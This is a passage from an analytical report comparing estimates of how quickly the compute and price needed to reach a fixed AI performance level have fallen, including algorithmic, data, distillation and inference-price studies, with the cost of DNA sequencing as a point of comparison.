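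| AdamW instead of a simpler optimiser | 1.87x |
| Rotary embeddings instead of the original way of encoding word order | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of an older activation function | 1.17x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05x |

The savings also overlapped. Reverting four parts together, to imitate an early Transformer, reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.3, compared with the 3.4 predicted from the individual measurements. Modern parts suit one another, so an old part reduces efficiency more in a modern network than in an old one. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers therefore overstates the total.

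They also compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer can refer directly to any earlier token within its length limit. With this change included, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by about 8x at their scale. Published estimates for improvements they didn't test give further factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying all of these gives 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

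### Savings that grow with scale

The missing factor may lie in how the savings change with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the largest with under 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

**loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)**

The constant 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of training can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, which means it increases by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

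In the version of the paper that Ho describes, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. When extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain from all the changes exceeded 20,000x. Such improvement is called scale-dependent because the same change in method reduces the compute needed by a larger factor on larger training runs.

The other change whose savings depended strongly on scale was Chinchilla scaling, which better balances the number of parameters with the amount of training text. The remaining changes saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested.

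The current revision of the paper puts the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352x, Chinchilla scaling 3.7x and everything else 2.6x. The abstract still gives a total of 6,930x, or 2.23x a year, the rate that Ho quotes.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the speed of progress is closer to the 2024 study's than it seems. A 22,000-fold gain over the same eleven years is 2.5x a year. It would match a halving time of eight months only if the period were slightly under ten years. The two studies disagree mainly about the cause, since two inventions account for nearly all of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues find.

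Their total for 2023 relies on extending the LSTM curve to more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run, which used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x. Over eleven years, that is only 1.8x to 2.6x a year. But researchers spent years learning to train large Transformers well and never did the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap by more than 25%.

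### How one invention can look like many

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for the cost of repeating an old model. A new network design appears in year 0, and nobody improves on it. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, it performs as well as the old design with twice the compute, and this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The largest training run grows tenfold each year.

| Year | Largest run, new design (FLOP) | Old design would need | Apparent saving | FLOP to repeat the year-0 model |
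|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2x | 10¹⁸ |
| 1 | 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4x | 10¹⁸ |
| 2 | 10²⁰ | 8 × 10²⁰ | 8x | 10¹⁸ |
| 3 | 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²² | 16x | 10¹⁸ |

There was only one invention, but comparing each year's largest model with the old design shows compute efficiency doubling every year, which can look like the result of continuing invention. Repeating the year-0 model takes exactly as many FLOP in year 3 as it did in year 0.

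In a real example from Gundlach and colleagues, the compute efficiency of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. The growth rate is zero when the baseline is ordinary Transformers, because the mixture-of-experts models are always about twice as efficient as those.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the earlier version of the paper to calculate how much of past progress would remain if compute had stayed the same. With compute growing as it did, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, or 3.5x a year. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved only 155-fold, or 1.9x a year. Most of that 155-fold gain still comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, so a developer repeating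 a model that was already a Transformer would save far less compute.

It isn't settled which improvements give the same gain at every scale and which give a larger gain as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues treat the twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models as the same at every scale. Forethought cites two other studies in which that gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP, and the other 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP.

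Scale-dependence also doesn't explain recent progress well. Ho notes that models improved a good deal in the year before his post, even though training compute didn't grow much. If most gains came from using old inventions at larger scale, progress should have slowed that year. Better data is a more likely explanation for the improvement.

### The case for better data

Ho began to doubt the usual account of progress by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved 10x a year, the newer model's methods would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two networks, despite several differences, have recognisably the same kind of design.

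Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the improvement came from better training text. Developers used to train on web pages with little selection. They now filter the pages heavily, tune the mixture of sources, and add large amounts of synthetic text (text written by other models) aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend a lot on data. Ho mentions that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. But Millidge thinks other changes began to matter more around 2025, such as the Muon optimiser and new network designs from DeepSeek and Google.

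Patel and Han tested the argument directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, a copy of the Reddit-linked pages that GPT-2 was trained on, and the latest was the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

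Moving from the 2019 to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes improved compute efficiency by 1.57x a year, with an error range of 1.49x to 1.65x.

Multiplying the 12x and 3.7x gains gives 44x, but 1.57x a year for six years gives only 15x. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because separate, additive effects for text and recipe explain 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The gains may be mostly independent in their effect on scores, but they clearly overlap when measured in compute, as they did when Gundlach and colleagues reverted several parts of a network together. Data still appears to contribute more, though how much more is uncertain.

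The gain from data selection may also be smaller for large models. A small network has little capacity to spare for bad text. A large one can absorb a lot of it and still learn from the good parts, and strict filtering may leave it with too little training text. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering helps at low compute but becomes harmful at high compute. If so, the gain from data selection shrinks with scale, while the Transformer's grows, and the 12x shouldn't be applied to a run the size of GPT-4's. On the other hand, Patel and Han left out synthetic text and newly written expert material, which account for much of what companies now spend on data.

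The choice of test also matters. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that added scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so training on patents helped little. A programming test might have reversed the order.

### Distillation

Distillation can save more compute than any filter. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much compute to train.

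That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Training BERT and then the first distilled copy takes 103% of the compute needed for BERT alone. Distillation also can't explain how the best models keep improving, since it needs a better model to copy.

It's hard to say how much distillation contributes to the measured rates. Ho and colleagues estimated 6x a year when they tried to exclude distilled models and 5x when they included them. This suggests that distillation isn't the main cause of the decline, but companies often don't disclose whether they used it, so the first sample probably still contained some distilled models. Scher deliberately includes them, on the grounds that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. That is the right choice for estimating how soon others can match a given model, but not for estimating the full cost of producing the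 capability.

### Which rate to use for an old model

GPT-4's final training run cost an estimated $40 million. The table shows how that cost would fall over three years if the compute needed fell at each rate, chips became cheaper by Epoch AI's figure of 1.49x a year, and utilisation stayed the same.

| Annual factor for compute | Source | Implied cost of GPT-4's level after three years |
|---|---|---|
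| 1.57x | Patel and Han | $3.1 million |
| 2.1x | Gundlach and colleagues | $1.3 million |
| 3x | The 2024 study | $450,000 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | $56,000 |
| 10x | Ho's judgement | $12,000 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | $3,000 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | $56 |

The figures in the bottom rows can't be the price of training such a model from scratch, because CloverLM and Puro-2B each cost thousands of dollars to train in 2026 and perform far below GPT-4.

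High rates also don't fit longer periods. If the compute needed had fallen 10x a year since 2020, matching GPT-3 would now take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is roughly a ninetieth of what nanochat needed in January 2026 to match GPT-2, a weaker model. However, Ho offers 10x as a current rate and is unsure how fast progress was before companies began to invest heavily in post-training.

For a model like GPT-2 or GPT-3, which had little or no post-training, the best-supported estimate is that the compute needed falls by 1.5x to 2x a year. This range comes from actual training runs, and Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57x falls within it even though they used different models and tests. The 3x figure describes progress in loss while training runs were growing rapidly, so part of it may be due to scale. It seems reasonable as an optimistic assumption for reproducing a pre-trained model, but not as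 the central one.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1x a year comes from a comparison that starts with an LSTM. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so later models that matched it could save compute only through Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and text and through smaller improvements. A model trained after 2022 with a good balance already has the savings from both the Transformer and Chinchilla. Projecting 2.1x a year from such a model assumes that researchers will find something else that saves as much compute as the Transformer did.

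Rates of 6x to 20x are better suited to estimating how much less pre-training compute the next developer will need to match a recent model's benchmark scores. They make sense for about a year after the level is first reached, provided the developer can learn from stronger models and let its own model reason at length. The 60x average depends too heavily on one level of the index to be used for cost estimates.

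## Does the cost of running a model at a fixed level fall as well?

The price of running a model at a fixed performance level has also fallen, and most studies find that it has fallen faster than the cost of training one. Published rates of decline range from less than 2x to 900x a year. But these rates are for the prices customers pay, which can fall even if training gets no cheaper. For recent models, the two costs are hard to separate, because a developer can often reach the same score by spending more on either training the model or running it (inference).

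### Two ways to buy a score

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how reasoning models keep getting more accurate on many tasks as users spend more on running them. A weaker model that thinks for longer can therefore match a stronger one that answers quickly.

In an invented example, model A cost $10 million to train and model B cost $100 million. Spending ten times as much on each question adds ten points to either model's score.

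| Spent per question | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 50% | 60% |
| $0.10 | 60% | 70% |
| $1.00 | 70% | 80% |

A developer who wants a score of 60% can train B and pay one cent per question to run it, or train A and pay ten cents. Choosing A saves $90 million on training and adds nine cents to every question, so A is cheaper overall for up to a billion questions. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the extra running cost is $18.

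The training cost of reaching 60% is thus $100 million if each answer may cost one cent, and $10 million if it may cost ten cents. Suppose one developer reaches 60% with B, and a year later another reaches it with A by running it for longer on each answer. The training cost would seem to have fallen tenfold, although nobody had found a cheaper way to train anything. For a reasoning model, a fixed-level training cost means little without a limit on spending per answer. METR (2026) avoids this problem by describing each model with a curve that shows its score at each level of spending.

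The 2026 study *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* gives a real example of the effect. With the same training, an AI agent fixed one software fault 47% of the time when it thought briefly and 99% of the time when it thought at length. Replacing the original fault report with structured descriptions brought the rate to 99.6%, so better instructions could also produce the higher score.

Longer thinking can't always replace training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, this is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). But such training also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of running compute. In the example, A might never reach 80%, no matter how much was spent on each question.

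### The 9x to 900x range

Companies that sell access to a model usually charge per million tokens, with one price for the text a customer sends and another for the text the model writes. Epoch AI averaged the two, giving the price of the customer's text three times as much weight. It left reasoning models out of its best-known price series because they use many more tokens per answer.

It then used each new record score on six benchmarks as a threshold. For each threshold, it fitted a line to the successive record-low prices of models that scored at least that high, much as Scher did with training compute.

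The price of reaching one threshold, GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, fell 40x a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Microsoft's Phi 4 cost $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices give a fall of 27x a year. The 40x figure comes from a fitted line, which is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's price and ends below Phi 4's.

This performance level is a rather unreliable threshold. GPT-4 scored 33% on a test where guessing gives 25%, and Epoch AI took that score from a slightly later version of the model. The scores have a standard error of about three points, so a model could easily score on the wrong side of the threshold.

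Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, the price fell between 9x and 900x a year, with a median of 50x. In Epoch AI's fitted prices, the slowest fall, 9x a year, was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a programming test, measured over 18 months. The fastest, 900x a year, was for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. That is a 63-fold fall, and the 900x figure is reached only by assuming that prices kept falling at the fitted rate for another five months.

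When Epoch AI excluded data from before 2024, the median rose to 200x a year. Epoch AI interprets this as a recent acceleration. That may be right, but shorter periods also make extreme annual rates more likely.

### Pricing the whole test

A price per token can mislead when newer models use more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price at the time. Their data include reasoning models and run from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and fitted this equation:

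**log(price of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time**

The logit is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The coefficient c measures how fast the price changes at a fixed score.

| Benchmark | All models (90% interval) | Open-weight models | Open-weight, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4x to 11.5x) | 4.6x | 3.2x |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7x (5.3x to 25.9x) | 4.7x | 3.3x |
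| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7x (0.7x to 32x) | – | – |

They summarise the first column as a fall of 5x to 10x a year. For software repairs, the interval is wide enough to include no fall.

The other columns are meant to isolate technical progress. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Dividing the open-weight rates by the rate at which hardware gets cheaper leaves about 3x a year. Gundlach and colleagues read Rahman's hardware figure as a 30% yearly fall in cost, or 1.43x. If it is instead a 30% rise in performance per dollar, as Rahman's title describes it, the remainder is about 3.5x.

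The choice of models matters much more. Across all open-weight models, including those that were poor value, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2x a year before correcting for hardware. The performance level also makes a large difference, with the price falling 31x a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7x in the lowest.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3x to 18x a year. As with training, each performance level gets cheaper to reach, but developers move on to more expensive levels. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much computation, the new record score costs ten times as much as the previous one. Among the best-value models, roughly half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per test.

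AI can remain cheap compared with human workers even as the cost of running it rises. Redwood Research attributes the rise to models completing longer tasks. It estimates that current frontier models cost about 3% as much as human workers on tasks that the models complete successfully half the time, and that this ratio hasn't increased.

### Price per token and price per task

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures the price per token and the price per completed task separately. These prices can move in opposite directions. If tokens become 40% cheaper but a model uses twice as many per task, each task costs 20% more.

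The study covers 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu first followed the price of each model after its release, from January 2025 to July 2026. These prices fell by only 7% a year. He then estimated how price depends on both capability and month, to measure how much cheaper a token from an equally capable model became. That price fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4).

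The difference arises because sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model, and instead release a better one at a similar price. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu finds no fall from January to July 2026.

The estimated rate depends on how one measures capability. Zhu tried three ways of handling errors in the capability scores, each with and without six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The six estimates put the fall in price at between 1.4x and 2.4x a year. Without the suspect benchmarks, two of the three intervals include the possibility that the price did not fall. The firmer finding is that the price at constant capability fell several times as fast as the prices of existing models in all six central estimates.

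Zhu concludes that the data "do not establish a quality-adjusted decline" in the cost of completed tasks. Zhu reported a decline in the first version of the paper but withdrew that finding in the November 2026 version. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, made in July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. All the resulting intervals include both a rise and a fall in cost, so these data can't show whether tasks became cheaper.

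Zhu's analysis also doesn't refute a newer estimate from Epoch AI. Zhu reports that Emberson and Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given performance level has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023, if one always uses the cheapest combination of model and thinking time. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate.

Zhu's 1.7x annual fall in price per token is still far below Epoch AI's median of 50x. Averaging over the whole market explains little of the gap, because the price of the cheapest model above a fixed capability also fell only 1.6x to 2.3x a year in Zhu's data. The choice of period and capability level probably matters more. Epoch AI's series ends in early 2025, about when Zhu's begins. Epoch AI also tracks prices from the first model to reach each level. At least seven models had already passed each of Zhu's thresholds at the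 start, so the steepest price cuts had probably already happened.

### Why prices can fall faster than costs

A price includes the seller's margin, which competition can shrink. Suppose a company spends $1 on computing for every million tokens and charges $4. Two years later, it spends $0.50 and rivals have forced its price down to $0.60. Its cost has halved, but its price has fallen nearly sevenfold. The company can't cut its price so much faster than its cost again, because almost no margin is left. A company may also sell below cost for a while to win customers. Gundlach and colleagues removed models listed as free, which they took to be promotional offers.

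Outsiders can seldom tell how much of a price cut comes from a lower profit margin. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-3 from $60 to $20 per million tokens by September 2022, with no change in the model's score. Epoch AI suspects that lower margins explain some of the price falls in its series but found no clear evidence. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* credits both competition and greater efficiency.

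The cost of running a model can fall much faster than the cost of training it, because running cost depends mainly on the model's size. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, however much text the developer used in training. A developer who expects many customers can therefore train a small model on far more text than would minimize the training cost. By the Chinchilla equation, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 3.2 trillion tokens should match GPT-3's loss. It needs 25 times less compute than GPT-3 for each token it produces, but only 2.4 times less for training. Developers can also make small models that are cheap to run by distilling a larger model, and the price per token need not include the larger model's cost.

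Chips may also improve faster for running models than for training them. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. The measure of running capacity includes arithmetic, memory and the connections between chips. These figures describe total capacity, not price, but if they reflect better chips, dividing a fall in running prices by the gain in FLOP per dollar understates how much of the fall came from hardware.

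Running prices are therefore a poor guide to training costs. At GPT-3's level on the MMLU exam, the price per million tokens fell from $60 in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 10x a year. The cost of training to GPT-3's multiple-choice scores fell only about 3x a year. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B was one of the models that set a new low for the running price during that period, at $0.08. Luo and colleagues estimate that it cost over $1.5 million to train, almost as much as Meta's copy of GPT-3 had cost two years earlier, though Llama-3.2-3B was a much better model than GPT-3.

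The rates for running and training aren't interchangeable, even when they look alike. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines the 3.2x a year from *The Price of Progress* with estimates based on training because the two kinds of measurement are roughly consistent. But the 3.2x estimate has a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x, which is consistent with almost any moderate rate. The estimate also includes savings from small models that may have been expensive to train.

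In September 2026, Epoch AI published an article headlined "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", with a rate of 13x a year. That rate appears to be Emberson and Roodman's estimate for running models, so it can't show whether the cost of training has fallen faster than the cost of DNA sequencing.

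## How fast has DNA sequencing become cheaper?

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022, or 1.8x a year on average. More than half of the halvings in cost came in the four years after July 2007, when laboratories switched to a new method. In the decade after 2012, the cost fell only about 1.3x a year, more slowly than Moore's law. Companies now advertise genome sequencing for $200 or less, but those prices cover fewer costs than the older figures.

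### Sanger sequencing

A DNA molecule is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. Sequencing means finding their order. DNA synthesis, or building a chain in a chosen order, is a separate technology with its own prices. A human genome has about 3 billion bases, counting one copy of each chromosome. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), laboratories can't read a genome from end to end in one step. They break the DNA into pieces, find the order of bases in each piece, and use a computer to work out how the pieces fit together. The sequence from one piece is called a read.

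Until 2007, the large American sequencing centres used a method named after the biochemist Frederick Sanger. The laboratory takes many copies of one piece of DNA and adds an enzyme that builds a matching strand beside each copy, one base at a time. A few of the bases the laboratory supplies are altered so that a strand can't grow past them. Strands therefore stop growing at random points, which leaves a mixture of strands of every length. Each of the four kinds of altered base carries a dye of a different colour.

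An electric field then pulls the strands through a thin tube called a capillary. Short strands travel fastest, and a laser reads the colour at the end of each one as it passes. If the new strand begins GATTC, the first five lengths to arrive will end in G, A, T, T and C.

Sanger sequencing gives accurate reads of 500 to 600 bases, but each piece of DNA needs its own reaction and must be run separately through a capillary. Reading a human genome six times over, as is usual for this method, takes about 33 million reads, or some 340,000 runs of a machine with 96 capillaries.

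### Reading millions of pieces at once

Massively parallel sequencing reads all the pieces at the same time. In the version sold by Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, the laboratory spreads the pieces over a glass surface called a flow cell. Each piece sticks in one place, and an enzyme copies it into a small cluster that is bright enough to photograph.

The machine then washes dyed bases over the surface. Each base carries a chemical block, so every growing strand takes on exactly one. A camera records the colour of every cluster, which gives the next base of every piece. The machine removes the dyes and blocks and starts again. After 150 rounds, it has read 150 bases from each piece.

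Each round of chemicals and photographs covers every piece of DNA on the flow cell, so the cost per base falls when the manufacturer fits more pieces on it. With Sanger sequencing, better machines and larger centres could make each reaction cheaper, but a centre still had to pay for millions of separate reactions. This is why costs fell much faster after the change of method. The cost of a genome fell by a factor of 1.5 a year until mid-2007, only slightly faster than Moore's law, and by a factor of 21 in the year to October 2008.

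Shorter reads are harder to place correctly in the genome, and laboratories make up for this partly by reading each position more times. The average number of reads per position is called the coverage. Prices today are usually quoted for a 30x genome, which has a coverage of 30 and takes about 90 billion bases of data.

### What NHGRI counted

The best-known cost figures come from the sequencing centres that NHGRI funded. According to NHGRI's data page, the figures include labour, administration, utilities, chemicals and other consumables, the first stage of data processing, overheads, and the purchase price of the sequencing machines, spread over three years.

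The centres left out quality control, the development of new methods, and all later analysis, such as comparing a person's genome with a reference and finding out what the differences mean. In a study described in an interview in kevin-gattaca's *Q&A* (2011), Mark Gerstein of Yale and his colleagues argued that such omissions make sequencing projects look much cheaper than they are. For patients, the omitted costs can exceed those the centres counted. Clinical interpretation and genetic counselling often cost several thousand dollars, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023).

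The "genome" in the series is also a theoretical one. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, explain that the centres reported the cost of a megabase (a million bases) averaged over whatever they were sequencing. In 2005, that was mostly animals. NHGRI then worked out what a human genome would have cost:

**cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage**

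The required coverage changed with the method, and the effect was large in 2008:

| Date | Method | Cost per megabase | Coverage | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Sanger | $397.09 | 6x | $7.1 million |
| January 2008 | 454, an early parallel method | $102.13 | 10x | $3.1 million |
| April 2008 | Illumina and its rival SOLiD | $15.03 | 30x | $1.4 million |

In six months, the cost of raw data fell 26-fold, but the cost of a genome fell only 5.3-fold because each genome needed five times as much data as before. The cost per genome is the better measure for someone who wants a usable genome, although it depends on NHGRI's judgement that 30x coverage with short reads is as good as 6x coverage with long reads.

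The product being priced has also changed. Since 2008, the series has been calculated on the assumption that the laboratory can line up its reads against an existing human genome, whereas in 2001 one purpose of sequencing was to create that reference. Wetterstrand and LoTempio suggest that the $1,000 genome is really "the $1000 alignment", and point out that the expensive first genome made the cheap later ones possible.

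NHGRI estimates that the first genome cost $500 million to $1 billion, a figure the series leaves out. The better-known $2.7 billion is what the United States spent on the whole Human Genome Project, including maps, work on other species and research on ethics. Starting a cost curve at $2.7 billion instead of $95 million adds a 28-fold fall that has little to do with cheaper sequencing.

### The annual factors

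Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, list the cost per genome for nearly every quarter. It gives these rates:

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001–May 2022 | $95.3 million | $525 | 1.8x |
| September 2001–July 2007 | $95.3 million | $8.9 million | 1.5x |
| July 2007–July 2011 | $8.9 million | $10,500 | 5.4x |
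| April 2012–May 2022 | $5,900 | $525 | 1.3x |
| July 2015–May 2022 | $1,360 | $525 | 1.15x |

The 5.4x annual rate comes from an 850-fold fall in the cost per genome over four years. The cost per megabase fell about 8x a year over the same period and 1.9x a year over the whole series.

The figures in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) aren't adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by roughly 60% over these years, so adjusting for inflation would raise the long-run rate only slightly, from 1.80x to about 1.84x.

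Even the 1.3x annual rate for the last decade depends heavily on one quarter. Between April and July 2015, the cost fell from $4,211 to $1,363 as the centres began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that the chemistry had hardly changed and that the gain came from running many machines side by side. Without that quarter, the rate from 2012 to 2022 would have been about 1.14x a year.

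The cost of sequencing a genome fell faster than Moore's law would predict over the whole period from 2001 to 2022, but more slowly over the last seven years of it. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's table includes what a genome would have cost if the cost had followed Moore's law since 2001. The actual cost was a little over half of that in October 2007, 1/600 of it in October 2015, and 1/150 of it in May 2022.

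Weak competition may be one reason for the slowdown. The centres' costs include what they paid for machines and chemicals, so a better machine doesn't reduce those costs if its supplier keeps the savings. NHGRI dropped the separate figures for Illumina's two early rivals at the start of 2013, when Illumina dominated production. Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code* (2022) puts Illumina's share of the world market at around 80%. The timing is consistent with weak competition, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the large savings from the new method had run out.

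The quarterly figures are noisy. The cost rose from $1,134 to $1,844 in the three months to November 2017 and fell back to $1,232 in the next three. The last two entries, both $525, also rest on very little data. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's production figures imply that the centres sequenced enough for only about 23 genomes in each of those quarters, compared with some 17,000 in the quarter to February 2020. Fortunately, the end point hardly matters here, because the cost was already $512 in November 2020. (The genome costs that Wetterstrand and LoTempio list after October 2015 differ from Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's and don't fit their own costs per megabase. Some rows have probably slipped.)

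The usual comparison of sequencing with Moore's law also understates how much cheaper computing has become. In 2011 the *New York Times* reported the 850-fold fall in sequencing costs and compared it with a fall of perhaps fourfold in computing costs. Koomey replied, in *NY Times.com article yesterday on the deluge of data from DNA sequencing*, that better algorithms also lower the cost of getting a computation done, and that Moore's law leaves them out.

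### From 2022 to 2026

NHGRI's series stops in May 2022, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve will replace it, because laboratories now use several technologies for different purposes. Later figures come mostly from manufacturers:

| Date | Cost of a genome | Source of the claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | $525 | NHGRI centres | Full production cost |
| 2022 | $100 | Ultima Genomics | Not stated |
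| Autumn 2022 | $200 | Illumina, NovaSeq X | Not stated |
| August 2025 | About $200 | Illumina | Not stated |
| February 2026 | $100 | Element Biosciences, VITARI | Apparently consumables |
| October 2026 | $60 | Ultima Genomics, UG200 | Chemicals for sequencing, at 30x |

Ultima Genomics, a newer American company, announced a $100 genome in 2022, shortly before Illumina announced its $200 genome. Illumina's price seems not to have changed since then, as its *Now that NGS is more affordable, how can we make it easier?* (2025) still gives "around $200". Element Biosciences (2026), another American company, claims a $100 genome for its VITARI machine, which is due to ship in the second half of 2026. Omics! Omics!'s *Element Previews High-Throughput VITARI* (2026) gives the price of the data as $1 per billion bases, or $90 for a 30x genome. The machine costs another $689,000.

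The lowest figure is $60 for a genome at 30x, which Ultima Genomics (2026) announced on 20 October. New consumables that double the output of each run made this price possible. The University of Minnesota's genomics centre (UMGC), which owns a UG200 sequencer, describes the $60 as "raw sequencing reagent cost", meaning the price of a run's chemicals and consumables, without labour, machines or analysis.

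The $60 is not directly comparable with NHGRI's $525, which also covered staff, machines and overheads. Comparing them anyway would suggest a strong recovery after a slow decade, with the cost falling nearly ninefold in under four and a half years, or 1.6x a year. Suppose, as an invented example, that $325 of the $525 went on reagents and $200 on everything else. If reagents fell to $60 and the rest stayed the same, a genome would now cost $260, about half as much as before, and the cost would have fallen by less than 1.2x a year. The real split is unknown because the centres merged their cost categories into one figure in 2009.

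The machine's cost per genome depends on how heavily it is used. Ultima Genomics lists the larger UG200 Ultra at $1.25 million, with a capacity of over 60,000 genomes a year. If a laboratory spreads the price over three years, as NHGRI did, and runs the machine at full capacity, the machine adds about $7 to the cost of each genome. At a tenth of that output, it adds about $70, which is more than the reagents cost. For VITARI, the same calculation gives about $28 at full capacity.

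UMGC's rates are a more realistic comparison. An outside customer pays $3,688 for a full wafer, the silicon disc that replaces the flow cell in Ultima's machines. The wafer yields 10 to 12 billion reads of about 300 bases, enough for 33 to 40 genomes at 30x coverage, so each genome costs $92 to $111. A customer with half as many samples pays $121 to $146 per genome.

A fall from NHGRI's $525 to $92–$111 would be 1.4x to 1.5x a year, but this is still a rough estimate. UMGC appears to charge separately for sample preparation, which would raise its price. Its listed rates are for wafers with half the output of the one behind the $60 claim, so they may come down. A university centre may also charge more or less than its costs.

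Tracking one company's price avoids some of these problems. Ultima's price fell from $100 in 2022 to $60 in 2026, or by about 1.1x a year, if both figures cover the same things.

Sequencing also gives a reason to be cautious about announced prices. According to MedTech Dive, Illumina hailed the arrival of the $1,000 genome when it unveiled the HiSeq X Ten in 2014. NHGRI's centres were then paying between $4,000 and $5,700 per genome, and their cost didn't drop below $1,000 until February 2019, partly because they kept using older machines alongside new ones. Adding the announced price to the cost curve in 2014 would have placed the $1,000 genome five years too early.

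### Is a $60 genome the same product?

Illumina argues that Ultima's genomes are cheaper partly because they are worse. Illumina (2025) compared the company's NovaSeq X with Ultima's older machine, the UG 100. Both had sequenced the same reference sample, for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a list of known variants (places where a genome differs from the standard reference). An error is a variant that the system misses or reports wrongly.

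Measured against the full list, the UG 100 made 6 times as many errors as the NovaSeq X on single-base changes and 22 times as many on inserted or deleted bases. Ultima measures the UG 100's accuracy only in what it calls the high-confidence region, which by Illumina's count leaves out 4.2% of the genome, including harmful variants in 793 genes.

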